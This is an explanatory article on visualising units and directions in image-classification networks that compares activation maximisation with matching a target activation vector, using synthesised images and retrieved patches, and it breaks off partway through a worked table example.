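# Activation maximisation and distance-minimising visualisation of neural network units

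## What a unit visualisation shows and how it is made

Unit visualisation is a family of methods for finding out which visual patterns a single unit of an image-recognition network responds to. Units, also called neurons, are the simple numerical components that make up the network's layers. People usually cannot tell from a unit's weights whether it responds to stripes, dog fur or car bodies, so researchers look for images that bring the unit into a chosen state and judge by eye what those images have in common.

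Activation maximisation searches for images that make a unit's value as large as possible. Distance-minimising visualisation, or target matching for short, searches for images that bring the values of a whole layer as close as possible to a chosen list of values. The two methods can produce different images for the same unit.

The approach is modelled on neurophysiology. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the search for a unit's "preferred stimuli" as the same experiment on an artificial network. This version is far more convenient because a researcher can record every unit for a million images and calculate how each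 pixel would have to change to raise a unit's value.

### From an image to a point in activation space

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image 256 pixels square has 196,608 numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional layer, a unit multiplies the numbers in a small window by a set of weights, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The network repeats this with the same weights at every window position, and the grid of results is one channel. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during visualisation.

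*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a programming tutorial, uses a middle layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier. At that layer, an image 256 pixels wide becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 512 channels. Each of the 1,024 positions therefore has a list of 512 numbers, one per channel, called its activation vector. The vector's length varies between layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) uses a variant of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. The variant's third convolutional layer has 384 numbers at each position. Its first fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, has no positions, just 4,096 numbers for the entire image.

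In a convolutional layer, "unit" can mean a channel's value at a single position or its average over all positions. The tutorial uses the average. The difference matters mainly when one wants to know which part of a picture produced the value.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence the unit at a given position. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet, a unit depends only on a window of 7 by 7 pixels. Later layers combine several positions of the layer below, so receptive fields grow with depth, and in a fully connected layer the receptive field is the whole image. Researchers who illustrate a convolutional unit with photographs tend to show crops, or image patches, the size of the receptive field, because the rest of the photograph could not have affected the unit's value.

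Now treat the numbers in an activation vector as coordinates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, define activation space as all possible combinations of unit activations, with the individual units as its basis vectors. In the VGG19 example the space has 512 dimensions, each unit is an axis, and each patch of an image lands on one point. In symbols, let $\Phi(x)$ be the activation vector that image $x$ produces, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The value of unit $i$ is then the inner product

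$$e_i \cdot \Phi(x).$$

If $e_i$ is replaced with a vector $v$ of length one that mixes several units, $v \cdot \Phi(x)$ is the activation along that direction. The space contains every possible combination of activation values, so a given point may not correspond to any image, natural or artificial.

### Why one might choose other axes

If two units nearly always rise and fall together, plotting their values against each other for many images gives points close to a diagonal line. A typical image might land at (3, 3), which takes two numbers to describe. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the description but not the network, and the same image then needs only one number, because its value is about 4.24 along the diagonal and zero across it.

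Principal component analysis does this for a whole layer. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) passed a million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. The analysis subtracts the mean vector from such data and finds the direction along which the data vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the previous ones, until there are as many directions as units. These directions are the principal components.

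In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) needed 42 principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, compared with 2,782 individual units. They take this as a sign that the layer's representations are distributed, with many units acting jointly, so explaining one unit at a time leaves out most of the activity.

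The first 42 principal components always capture at least as much variance as any other 42 perpendicular directions, so the informative part of that result is the size of the gap. A direction could also vary a great deal without affecting what the network does, so Dey and colleagues removed directions from the activations and measured how far classification accuracy fell. For most AlexNet layers, removing the highest-variance components did more damage than removing the highest-variance units. Some of that difference is expected, because the components carry more of the activity to begin with. The paper's conclusion is about networks like AlexNet.

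Principal components must be perpendicular, which can be a limitation, but there are other ways to choose directions. In their 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer of 28 striped filters that differed in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of dark and light. They then tested which methods recovered these three properties as separate directions, judging by eye from synthesised images. Principal component analysis found spacing and dark-light order but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which does not require perpendicular directions, found all three. Two other methods found none.

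Sparse autoencoders go further from the original axes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$\Phi(x) \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_k$ are the directions, and nearly all of the feature values $f_k(x)$ are zero for any one image. There can be many more directions than units, in which case they are not a basis in the strict mathematical sense, though the literature often uses the word anyway. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, place sparse autoencoders among the methods of dictionary learning, which learn a new set of directions from a layer's activations. The term "basis direction" below covers a unit, a principal component or a learned dictionary direction.

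The main motive for this work is that some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer, which responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A unit for the class "grocery store" that responds to both rows of vegetables and shopfronts is a milder case, because a single concept connects the two, while no such concept connects foxes and cars. Colin and colleagues connect such cases with superposition, in which single units respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns.

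Even so, units may be more than arbitrary directions in activation space. When Olah and colleagues visualised random directions, the results often seemed interpretable, but less often than the results for units. They cite two earlier studies that disagree: Bau, Zhou and others also found units interpretable more often than random directions, while Szegedy and others found random directions just as meaningful. Comparing units with directions fitted to the data would be a harder test than comparing them with random ones.

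### The objective and the source of the image

Once a researcher has settled on a direction, two choices remain, and discussions of visualisation often run them together.

Activation maximisation and target matching have different objectives. For a direction $v$, activation maximisation searches for the image that makes $v \cdot \Phi(x)$ largest. Target matching searches for the image that minimises the distance $\lVert \Phi(x) - t \rVert$ to a complete activation vector $t$. Because this distance depends on all the layer's activations, an image with the right value along $v$ still scores badly if its other values are far from those in $t$.

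These two objectives had names by 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues divided the synthesis of images from networks into "two general camps", activation maximisation and code inversion. Code inversion is target matching in which $t$ comes from a real photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put both into one optimisation framework, where switching from code inversion to activation maximisation only requires replacing a Euclidean distance with an inner product.

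The approaches were developed to answer different questions, though. Inversion was used to learn how much information about a particular picture survives in a layer. If a reconstruction has the right objects in the wrong positions, the layer has presumably discarded position. Studying a unit or a component by target matching requires a target that represents its direction rather than a photograph. Dey and colleagues (2025) obtain such targets by taking points at intervals along the direction.

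The other choice is where the images come from. A researcher can synthesise them, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to meet the objective as well as possible, or retrieve them from a collection. For maximisation, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Visual Explainability*, describe retrieving images by choosing a channel, passing images through the network, recording the channel's values, and displaying the patches that produced the highest ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) makes the same distinction between generative approaches, which alter an input, and dataset-based approaches, which select from existing samples.

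Each source of images has drawbacks, whatever the objective. Retrieved photographs look natural but contain more than the pattern of interest. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the collection may lack an image that would settle the question. Synthesis can in principle produce any image, so it tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable, unless the researcher adds a constraint that favours natural-looking images. The resulting image then depends on the constraint as well as the network.

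The two choices are independent, which gives four combinations. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced synthesis by maximisation in 2009. A familiar retrieval format comes from Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 study of convolutional networks. As Lee (2022) explains in a university lecture on that work, it shows each unit as a block of the nine patches that activate it most, cropped to the receptive field.

| | Maximise the value along one direction | Match a whole activation vector |
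|---|---|---|
| **Synthesise the image** | Images optimised from noise: Erhan and others in 2009, Olah and colleagues in 2017 | Inversion of a layer's code: Mahendran and Vedaldi |
| **Retrieve it from a dataset** | Top-activating patches: Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 | Nearest patches to a target: Dey and colleagues in 2025 |

The table is a simplification. In 2020 Dey and colleagues synthesised images whose activation vectors pointed in the same direction as a target vector. This criterion, cosine similarity, ignores the length of the vectors, but it is close to distance minimisation and would sit in the upper right of the table. By 2025 the same group had moved to retrieved patches for much the same purpose. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses maximisation, while *VITAL* (Görgün, 2025) synthesises images whose features match the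 distribution of features in real photographs, which fits neither column well.

The table shows which comparisons are fair. Comparing an optimised image in the style of Olah and colleagues with a set of nearest patches changes both the objective and the source, so the viewer cannot tell which of them produced the difference. A fair test of the objectives compares visualisations within one row of the table.

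### Two pictures of one unit

The objectives can give different results even within a row. Suppose an invented layer has only two units, where unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to grass, and the collection has two patches. Patch A shows a zebra in a meadow and produces activations (9, 8). Patch B shows a striped awning against a plain wall and produces (6, 0). Maximising unit 1 selects the zebra, because 9 is greater than 6. If the target is (9, 0), which keeps the zebra's value on unit 1 but has zero on unit 2, target matching selects the awning, because its distance from the target is 3 and the zebra's is 8.

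The zebra is by definition the picture that drives unit 1 hardest, while the awning shows what unit 1 contributes when the rest of the layer is quiet. The awning is the better guide to what unit 1 means here, but only because the example is set up so that the meadow has nothing to do with unit 1. If unit 1 in a real network reached high values only when unit 2 was also active, the awning would show a state that the network hardly ever enters, and the zebra would be closer to what the unit ordinarily does. A polysemantic unit may need more than one picture.

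Both sides describe their goal as a kind of isolation. Dey and colleagues hold that maximisation makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single basis vector from the effects of other directions in activation space. Olah and colleagues recommend optimisation because it separates the causes of a unit's response from other image content that merely accompanies them. The first claim is a comparison between the table's columns and the second between its rows, so both could be true.

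## The case for maximising activation

To maximise activation, a researcher has to specify only a direction $v$ in activation space. The result is the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; v \cdot \Phi(x),$$

the one whose activation vector $\Phi(x)$ reaches furthest along $v$. For a single unit $i$, $v$ is $e_i$. The length of $v$ doesn't matter, since doubling it doubles every image's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

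Synthesis and retrieval differ only in which images $x$ can be. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues allowed any image, which made the search an optimisation problem. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and others, uses the same formula but limits $x$ to a set of held-out images.

### Synthesising the image

The search starts from random noise. At each step the computer calculates the gradient of the score, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel changed. It then moves the whole image a small step in that direction:

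$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \nabla_x \big(v \cdot \Phi(x_t)\big).$$

The gradient for a mixed direction is the sum of the units' gradients, weighted by the entries of $v$, so the same procedure works for a principal component as for a unit.

The simplest case is a unit that multiplies the pixels by weights $w$ and adds the products. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so each step adds a little more of $w$, and the unit's filter gradually becomes visible over the initial noise. A striped filter, for example, produces a striped image. Pixel values need some limit because the score would otherwise grow for ever. In deeper layers, the gradient changes with the image and the score has many local peaks. The procedure climbs one of them, which may not be the highest.

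In this bare form, the method usually fails. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only unrecognisable noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip or merge positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but says the cause is not fully understood.

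One remedy is to subtract a penalty, or regulariser, $R(x)$ for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; v \cdot \Phi(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both suppress real edges along with the noise, because a sharp edge is also a high-frequency pattern.

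Another remedy is to randomly transform the image before each step, so the search in effect maximises the average score over many shifted, scaled and rotated copies. A noise pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment loses its score when the image moves, while a curve or an eye mostly keeps it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps per image for *Feature Visualization*. Each step padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

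They also changed what the search adjusts. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine detail. The search can adjust the coefficients $z$ of these waves in place of pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and the scaling factors $w$ (no longer a filter here) boost the low frequencies. Any image still has a description in this form, so the peaks of the score are where they were. The search moves faster through broad, smooth changes, however, and tends to end on a different peak. Whether this merely speeds up the search or also works as a hidden regulariser is a question that *Feature Visualization* leaves open.

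The recipe dates from 2017 and doesn't carry over well to later networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, a network that uses attention to process an image as a set of patches. The resulting images had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do, and adding transformations didn't help. The paper's alternative, MACO, splits each wave coefficient into a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of quantities to optimise and removes $\lambda$, and the only transformations needed are random crops and added noise.

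A much stronger constraint is a generator, a second network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. The search then runs over codes, and the pictures look far more natural. But a viewer can't easily tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### Retrieving patches

Ranking existing patches by $v \cdot \Phi(x)$ needs none of this machinery, but the result depends on the collection. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) reports the responses of 100 random units in each of four CaffeNet layers to more than 1.4 million ImageNet images. The strongest response in a random sample grew only about logarithmically with sample size, so each tenfold increase in the sample added roughly the same modest amount. Even the strongest response to any ImageNet image may be well below the unit's maximum.

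### What maximisation isolates

The simplest argument for maximisation is that people usually want to know what drives a unit. The image with the highest score answers that question by construction, at least among the images searched.

Maximisation also doesn't require the researcher to choose target values for the other units in the layer. For the VGG19 layer with 512 channels, a target vector includes 511 values for units that aren't being studied. Setting these to zero or to their averages is an assumption that affects the resulting image. In maximisation, the zeros in $e_i$ only exclude the other units from the score, though this has the drawback that their activations can also rise.

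The same preference holds at the output layer. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. An image can therefore reach a high probability for "ladybug" by lowering the scores of the other classes. *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the raw score because the images look better, and Zhu and Cangelosi do so because a high probability doesn't guarantee a high raw score. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues favours the probability when the aim is to find what is unique to a unit, so some defenders of maximisation evidently do take other units into account at times.

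Activation can also be maximised along any direction. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the direction of a "black and white" unit to that of a "mosaic" unit, and the resulting image was a black-and-white mosaic. Target matching can handle any direction too, but the researcher has to specify how far along it the target lies and from what baseline. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that random directions also gave coherent sets of images, so a coherent set is weak evidence that the network uses a direction in any particular way.

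The strongest argument for maximising activation is that it helps separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and co-authors, gives the example of unit 379 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those might take it for a clock detector. Synthesised images for the unit show curves. The clocks activated it strongly because they have round edges, and the hands and numerals happened to be in the same photographs.

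Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the strongest form of this reasoning in *Zoom In*. They argue that everything in the optimised image is there because it made the unit fire more, so the image establishes a causal link. To "isolate" something in this sense is to strip the image down to the content that drives the unit, even if the activations of other units also change. A synthesised curve contains edges and colour contrasts, to which many other units in the layer presumably respond, but this is consistent with the claim because the claim is only about what in the image makes unit 379 fire.

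The causal argument holds only to a degree. High-frequency noise causes a unit to respond in the same sense that a curve does, and an unconstrained search finds the noise. A regulariser is used to select among causes, but as a result, not everything in the image is there to make the unit fire. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges much of this by placing the methods on a spectrum. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but has less to do with how the network behaves in real use. Stronger regularisation gives more realistic images but brings back the risk of misleading correlations, with dataset search at the far end. The causal argument seems safe enough for random shifts or a smoothness penalty, which cannot add a clock around a curve, but a generator trained on photographs might well add one.

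*Zoom In* lists seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, so the case for them doesn't rest on synthesised images alone. The evidence includes the units' responses to artificially drawn curves and a version of the detectors whose weights the researchers set by hand. For a unit that responds to dog heads, *Zoom In* pairs synthesised images, which show what causes the unit to activate, with photographs, which can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the synthesis missed.

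### When a single maximum misleads

That second kind of stimulus is a problem because an optimiser returns one image even when the unit responds almost as strongly to very different ones. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain this with two types of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain angle and width only if the light and dark bands fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bands fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every placement, but one placement still gives a slightly stronger response than the others. Maximisation finds that placement and returns the same striped patch for both cells, so the images don't show the main difference between them.

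Starting again from different noise often doesn't help, since the searches tend to converge on similar images. Cadena and colleagues instead optimised a batch of images together, maximising

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the unit's value for image $i$, $P$ is the image's likelihood under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured in the activations of the preceding layer. The minimum distance is a better choice than the average. With the average, half the batch could settle on one placement of the stripes and half on the opposite one, and the batch would count as diverse.

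They then increased $\lambda$ while the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. In one of VGG-19's early layers, this made the closest pair of images at least twice as far apart as before, and up to 100 times as far apart for some units. Units in an untrained network with the same design showed much less of this tolerance, so training must have produced most of it. One trained unit responded to a dark grid at any position and rotation. A single maximal image would have shown one grid, but not that its position was irrelevant. The method's images produce slightly weaker responses than the strict maximum, but they give a better picture of what the unit tolerates.

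Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a simpler diversity term, which penalises images in a batch for having similar textures. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, ordinary optimisation gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which pointed to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ. *Curve Detectors* uses the term to test whether units are polysemantic. Optimisation for the curve units still produced curves with the term switched on, which would be surprising if some other feature activated them about as strongly.

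The opposite end of a direction can also be informative. Maximising $-v \cdot \Phi(x)$ gives the image that lowers the value most. If a unit's final step replaces negative values with zero, the maximisation has to use the value before that step, because afterwards every inhibiting image scores zero. The photographs with the most negative values for unit 379 contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation, so curves that face the wrong way inhibit the unit rather than leaving it unaffected. For principal components, both ends are necessary because their signs are arbitrary.

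Many researchers also look at photographs sampled from the whole range of activations. For unit 379, the moderate responses came from flatter or slightly rotated curves.

### Maximisation in recent work

In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure, with Fourier coefficients, random transformations and 1,000 steps, to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They treated each hidden dimension of the transformer as a channel and combined its values across all the image patches. Class images for ladybirds had red and black spots in all four networks. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the object many times, while the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to attention, but Fel and colleagues' findings suggest that this style of synthesis may instead work less well on transformers.

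Other recent papers maximise activation along directions that aren't single units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the sum of the units that contributed to a prediction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images for concept vectors, which are directions fitted to labelled examples of a concept such as "boat". Its objective divides $v \cdot \Phi(x)$ by the length of $\Phi(x)$, so activity in other directions lowers the score, which makes the method closer to target matching than plain maximisation is.

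Maximisation has also passed a test outside artificial networks. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a model to predict brain-scan responses from a network's activations, then synthesised images to maximise the predicted response of chosen brain regions. The images reliably drove the measured responses in those regions. This supports the causal claim better than any judgement by eye could, because the brain had no part in the optimisation.

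Researchers apply both synthesis and retrieval to sparse autoencoders. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained one on the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and synthesised an image for a feature associated with golf balls. Circles emerged from the noise first, then the texture of the balls. For another feature, he retrieved the top-activating photographs, which showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. He then edited the classifier's weights to suppress a feature associated with churches, and accuracy on churches fell almost to zero with little effect on other classes. Such an edit tests whether a feature affects the output, which a maximally activating image cannot show.

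*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) relies on retrieval alone. Its autoencoder has 8,192 features and was trained on the activations of a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. For each feature, Sharma ranked all the test patches by the feature's value and kept the top 50, then chose eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows. None matched its theme perfectly, and the landing-gear features also responded to nearby parts of the engine or fuselage.

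Blurring the top patch and its neighbours changed the network's prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same image. Some of that gap may reflect the difference between aircraft and sky. Setting a single feature to zero everywhere in the image never changed a prediction. That result is consistent with Flovik's, because his edit has an adjustable strength and can do much more than remove one feature's contribution.

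Retrieval doesn't settle what feature 2545 responds to. Sharma describes its main theme as rear landing gear, but all 50 of its top patches come from Boeing 737s. Blurring the selected patch lowered the feature's value by 0.832, compared with 0.025 for a random patch, so something in that patch drives it. But the blur removes everything in the patch at once, so the result would be much the same whether the feature responds to landing gear in general or to some other detail of a 737 beside the wheels.

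## The case for matching a target activation vector

Target matching grew out of attempts to reconstruct a picture from the activations it had produced. Mahendran and Vedaldi pass a photograph $x_0$ through a network, keep all the values of one layer as the target $t = \Phi(x_0)$, and set the photograph aside. They then search for an image that produces nearly the same values:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; C\,\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - t\rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2} + R_\alpha(x) + R_{TV}(x).$$

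The loss is the fraction, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that makes every activation in the layer zero, whatever the layer's usual scale. This lets one default setting, $C = 1$, balance the match against the two regularisers in very different layers.

$R_{TV}$ is a total variation penalty that squares the differences between neighbouring pixels. Squaring removes the isolated spikes that otherwise appeared in the reconstructions, but makes the image a little blurrier. $R_\alpha$ keeps pixels from becoming too bright, using a penalty that rises steeply with intensity and a hard limit at twice the typical value. Excess brightness is less of a problem here than in maximisation, because overshooting the target adds to the loss.

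The search starts from random noise, so its only information about the photograph is $t$, and it runs for about 300 steps. Different starting points lead to different reconstructions, and the layer ignores whatever varies between them. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore judge a reconstruction by its activations and don't require it to look like the photograph. An image that looks different but produces the same activations is more informative than one that resembles the photograph.

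A target taken from a photograph also has at least one exact match, the photograph itself, so any remaining error comes from the search or the regularisers. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested their method on HOG, a hand-designed description of an image by the orientations of its edges. Their average error over 100 images was 36.6%, compared with 60.1% for an earlier method, HOGgle. HOG sorts edges into orientation bins with sharp boundaries. Making these boundaries gradual reduced the error to 11.6%, presumably because it gave the search more useful gradients. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that no matching image exists.

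### Destinations and weights

The same program performs activation maximisation if the loss becomes

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\, t \cdot \Phi(x),$$

where $Z$ is a scaling constant. The formula still contains a vector $t$, but its role has changed. In inversion $t$ is a destination, and a zero in place $j$ means that unit $j$ should be at zero, so any activity there adds to the loss. In maximisation $t$ is a list of weights, and a zero in place $j$ only leaves unit $j$ out of the score. The vector $e_i$ can serve either purpose, but as a destination it describes a layer in which only unit $i$ is active.

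Mahendran and Vedaldi also describe two intermediate cases. One is a mask $M$, a list of ones and zeros that restricts the distance to some of the units:

$$\frac{\lVert (\Phi(x) - t) \odot M \rVert^2}{\lVert t \odot M \rVert^2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If $M$ keeps only unit $i$, the search finds an image that gives the unit a chosen value, and the other units can do anything. The objective still minimises a distance, but it isolates unit $i$ no better than maximisation does. Any advantage that matching has must therefore come from including the whole vector in the distance.

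The other case, caricaturisation, uses a photograph's activations as weights, with negative values set to zero. Maximising the inner product then exaggerates the combination of units that the photograph activated. Inactive units have a weight of zero, so they can become active without lowering the inner product.

### Points along a direction

Inversion shows what a layer retains about a particular photograph, which is of limited use for understanding a direction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues, instead maps common combinations of units in two dimensions. The article compares units to letters, which are a basis for English, and says that seeing how letters combine into words gives far more insight into what the language can express. On the map of one InceptionV1 layer, Carter and colleagues manually found three paths that each varied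 one property: the number of fruit, the number of people, and how blurred the foliage was.

In 2020, Dey and colleagues set out to find such paths automatically, without first reducing the layer to two dimensions, which loses much of the information. They borrowed the idea of a tuning dimension from neuroscience, where it means a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. For cells that respond to edges, orientation is one such property. Neuroscientists usually need decades of trial and error to establish a tuning dimension, because recording from living cells is slow and expensive.

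They started with the million activation vectors described earlier, each from a random position in a photograph. They chose random positions because always using the centre would have favoured whatever people tend to put in the middle of a picture, and they avoided the outermost positions because of artefacts at the border. They then fitted a set of directions to the vectors with one of four standard techniques: principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) or locally linear embedding.

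Next they chose 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values observed along a direction. For a principal component $v$, the point at value $c$ corresponds to the activation vector

$$t(c) = \mu + c\,v,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. At $c = 0$ the target is the layer's average state, and the two ends represent opposites. Dey and colleagues also tried spacing the points so that equal numbers of observed activations fell between them. Most activations are at or near zero, so this crowded the points together there, and the resulting images were less informative.

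For each point they synthesised an image by maximising its mean cosine similarity to the target:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{t \cdot \Phi_p(x)}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert \Phi_p(x)\rVert},$$

where $\Phi_p(x)$ is the activation vector at position $p$ and $P$ is the number of positions. Each term is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Averaging over positions fills the whole image with the pattern. Matching the target at a single position gave images that were harder to interpret. The search also needed the Fourier description and random transformations used for maximisation, because adjusting pixels directly gave images that resembled noise. Changing the objective doesn't remove that problem.

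### What the 2020 tests found

In the test on artificial striped filters, where the correct answer was known, only independent component analysis recovered the spacing, angle and dark-light order of the stripes. Each technique gave the same result with three components as with six, so the failures weren't simply due to using too few components.

The failure of NMF may be due more to the visualisation than to NMF itself. NMF describes every activation vector as a sum of fixed patterns with no negative values, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful variation along any of its dimensions and suggested that excluding negative values might be responsible. But a point along one NMF dimension, with the others at zero, corresponds to $c\,h$, a multiple of a single pattern $h$. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every positive $c$ gives the same objective,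 and the images should look alike even if $h$ is an excellent direction. Principal components mostly avoid this problem because $\mu + c\,v$ usually changes direction as $c$ grows.

The true tuning dimensions of the first two layers of InceptionV1 were not known, so Dey and colleagues predicted seven from a catalogue of units that Olah and others had compiled by hand. These were the three stripe properties and four colour contrasts (green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red). Independent component analysis with 16 components found all seven in both layers. Principal component analysis missed stripe spacing and the green-red contrast in the first layer, and only the green-red contrast in the second.

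These results for two early layers are encouraging, but the scoring was generous. Dey and colleagues knew which properties they were looking for when they examined the images, and they warn about confirmation bias themselves. The score also counts only the expected properties that turned up, so components with no recognisable meaning don't lower it. Deeper layers would be harder to score this way because their units are more varied, there is no clear list of expected dimensions, and each dimension takes about two minutes to interpret by eye.

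The tests also compared ways of choosing directions, using the same visualisation method throughout. They show that target matching can reveal a property that changes along a direction, but they do not show that maximising at each end of the same direction would have missed it.

### Retrieving the nearest patches

The 2025 paper revises the same manuscript, which Dey and colleagues first posted in November 2020 under its earlier title. The steps outlined on its project page are still to sample activations, fit a basis and visualise points along each basis vector. The visualisations now use real image patches instead of synthesised images, and Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

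The first step, as in 2020, is to take one activation vector at random from each ImageNet image. The vectors come from before the layer's nonlinearity, which would set every negative value to zero and so reduce the low end of a unit's range to a single point. Also, a long enough line through the mean along a principal component would reach negative values, which no image could produce after the nonlinearity.

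The second step is to choose the basis vectors, which can be either the units themselves or the principal components of the sampled activations. Both choices produce the same kind of picture, so they can be compared.

The researcher then builds the targets by spacing $m$ points uniformly between the minimum and maximum values observed along a basis vector and writing each point as a complete activation vector. For a principal component, the natural baseline is the mean, as in 2020. For a unit, the target has the chosen value at that unit's position and baseline values everywhere else. A unit's average may well be negative before the nonlinearity, so zero isn't necessarily a neutral baseline.

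For each target $t$, the method then searches the image collection for the $k$ patches with the smallest distance

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - t \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big(\Phi_j(x) - t_j\big)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. The search needs no gradients, starting noise or regulariser. Showing several patches per target also helps the viewer, because something that appears in only one of them is probably incidental.

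Each patch is the size of the receptive field. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that in AlexNet this is 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth. A row for an early layer might show tiny edges and colours, while a row for a fully connected layer shows whole photographs, including incidental content.

In the last step, the viewer interprets the row by reading it from the lowest value to the highest and trying to say what changes. The project's interactive display lets visitors do this for units and principal components in every layer of AlexNet, but only for principal components in the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

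### A row in miniature

The invented layer from the first section, with one unit for stripes and one for grass, shows what this procedure adds. Suppose the collection now has six patches:

| Patch | Unit 1 (stripes) | Unit 2 (grass) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 8 |
| Curtain with faint stripes | 3 | 1 |
| Striped blanket on grass | 3 | 7 |
| Striped awning | 6 | 0 |
| Zebra in a meadow | 9 | 8 |

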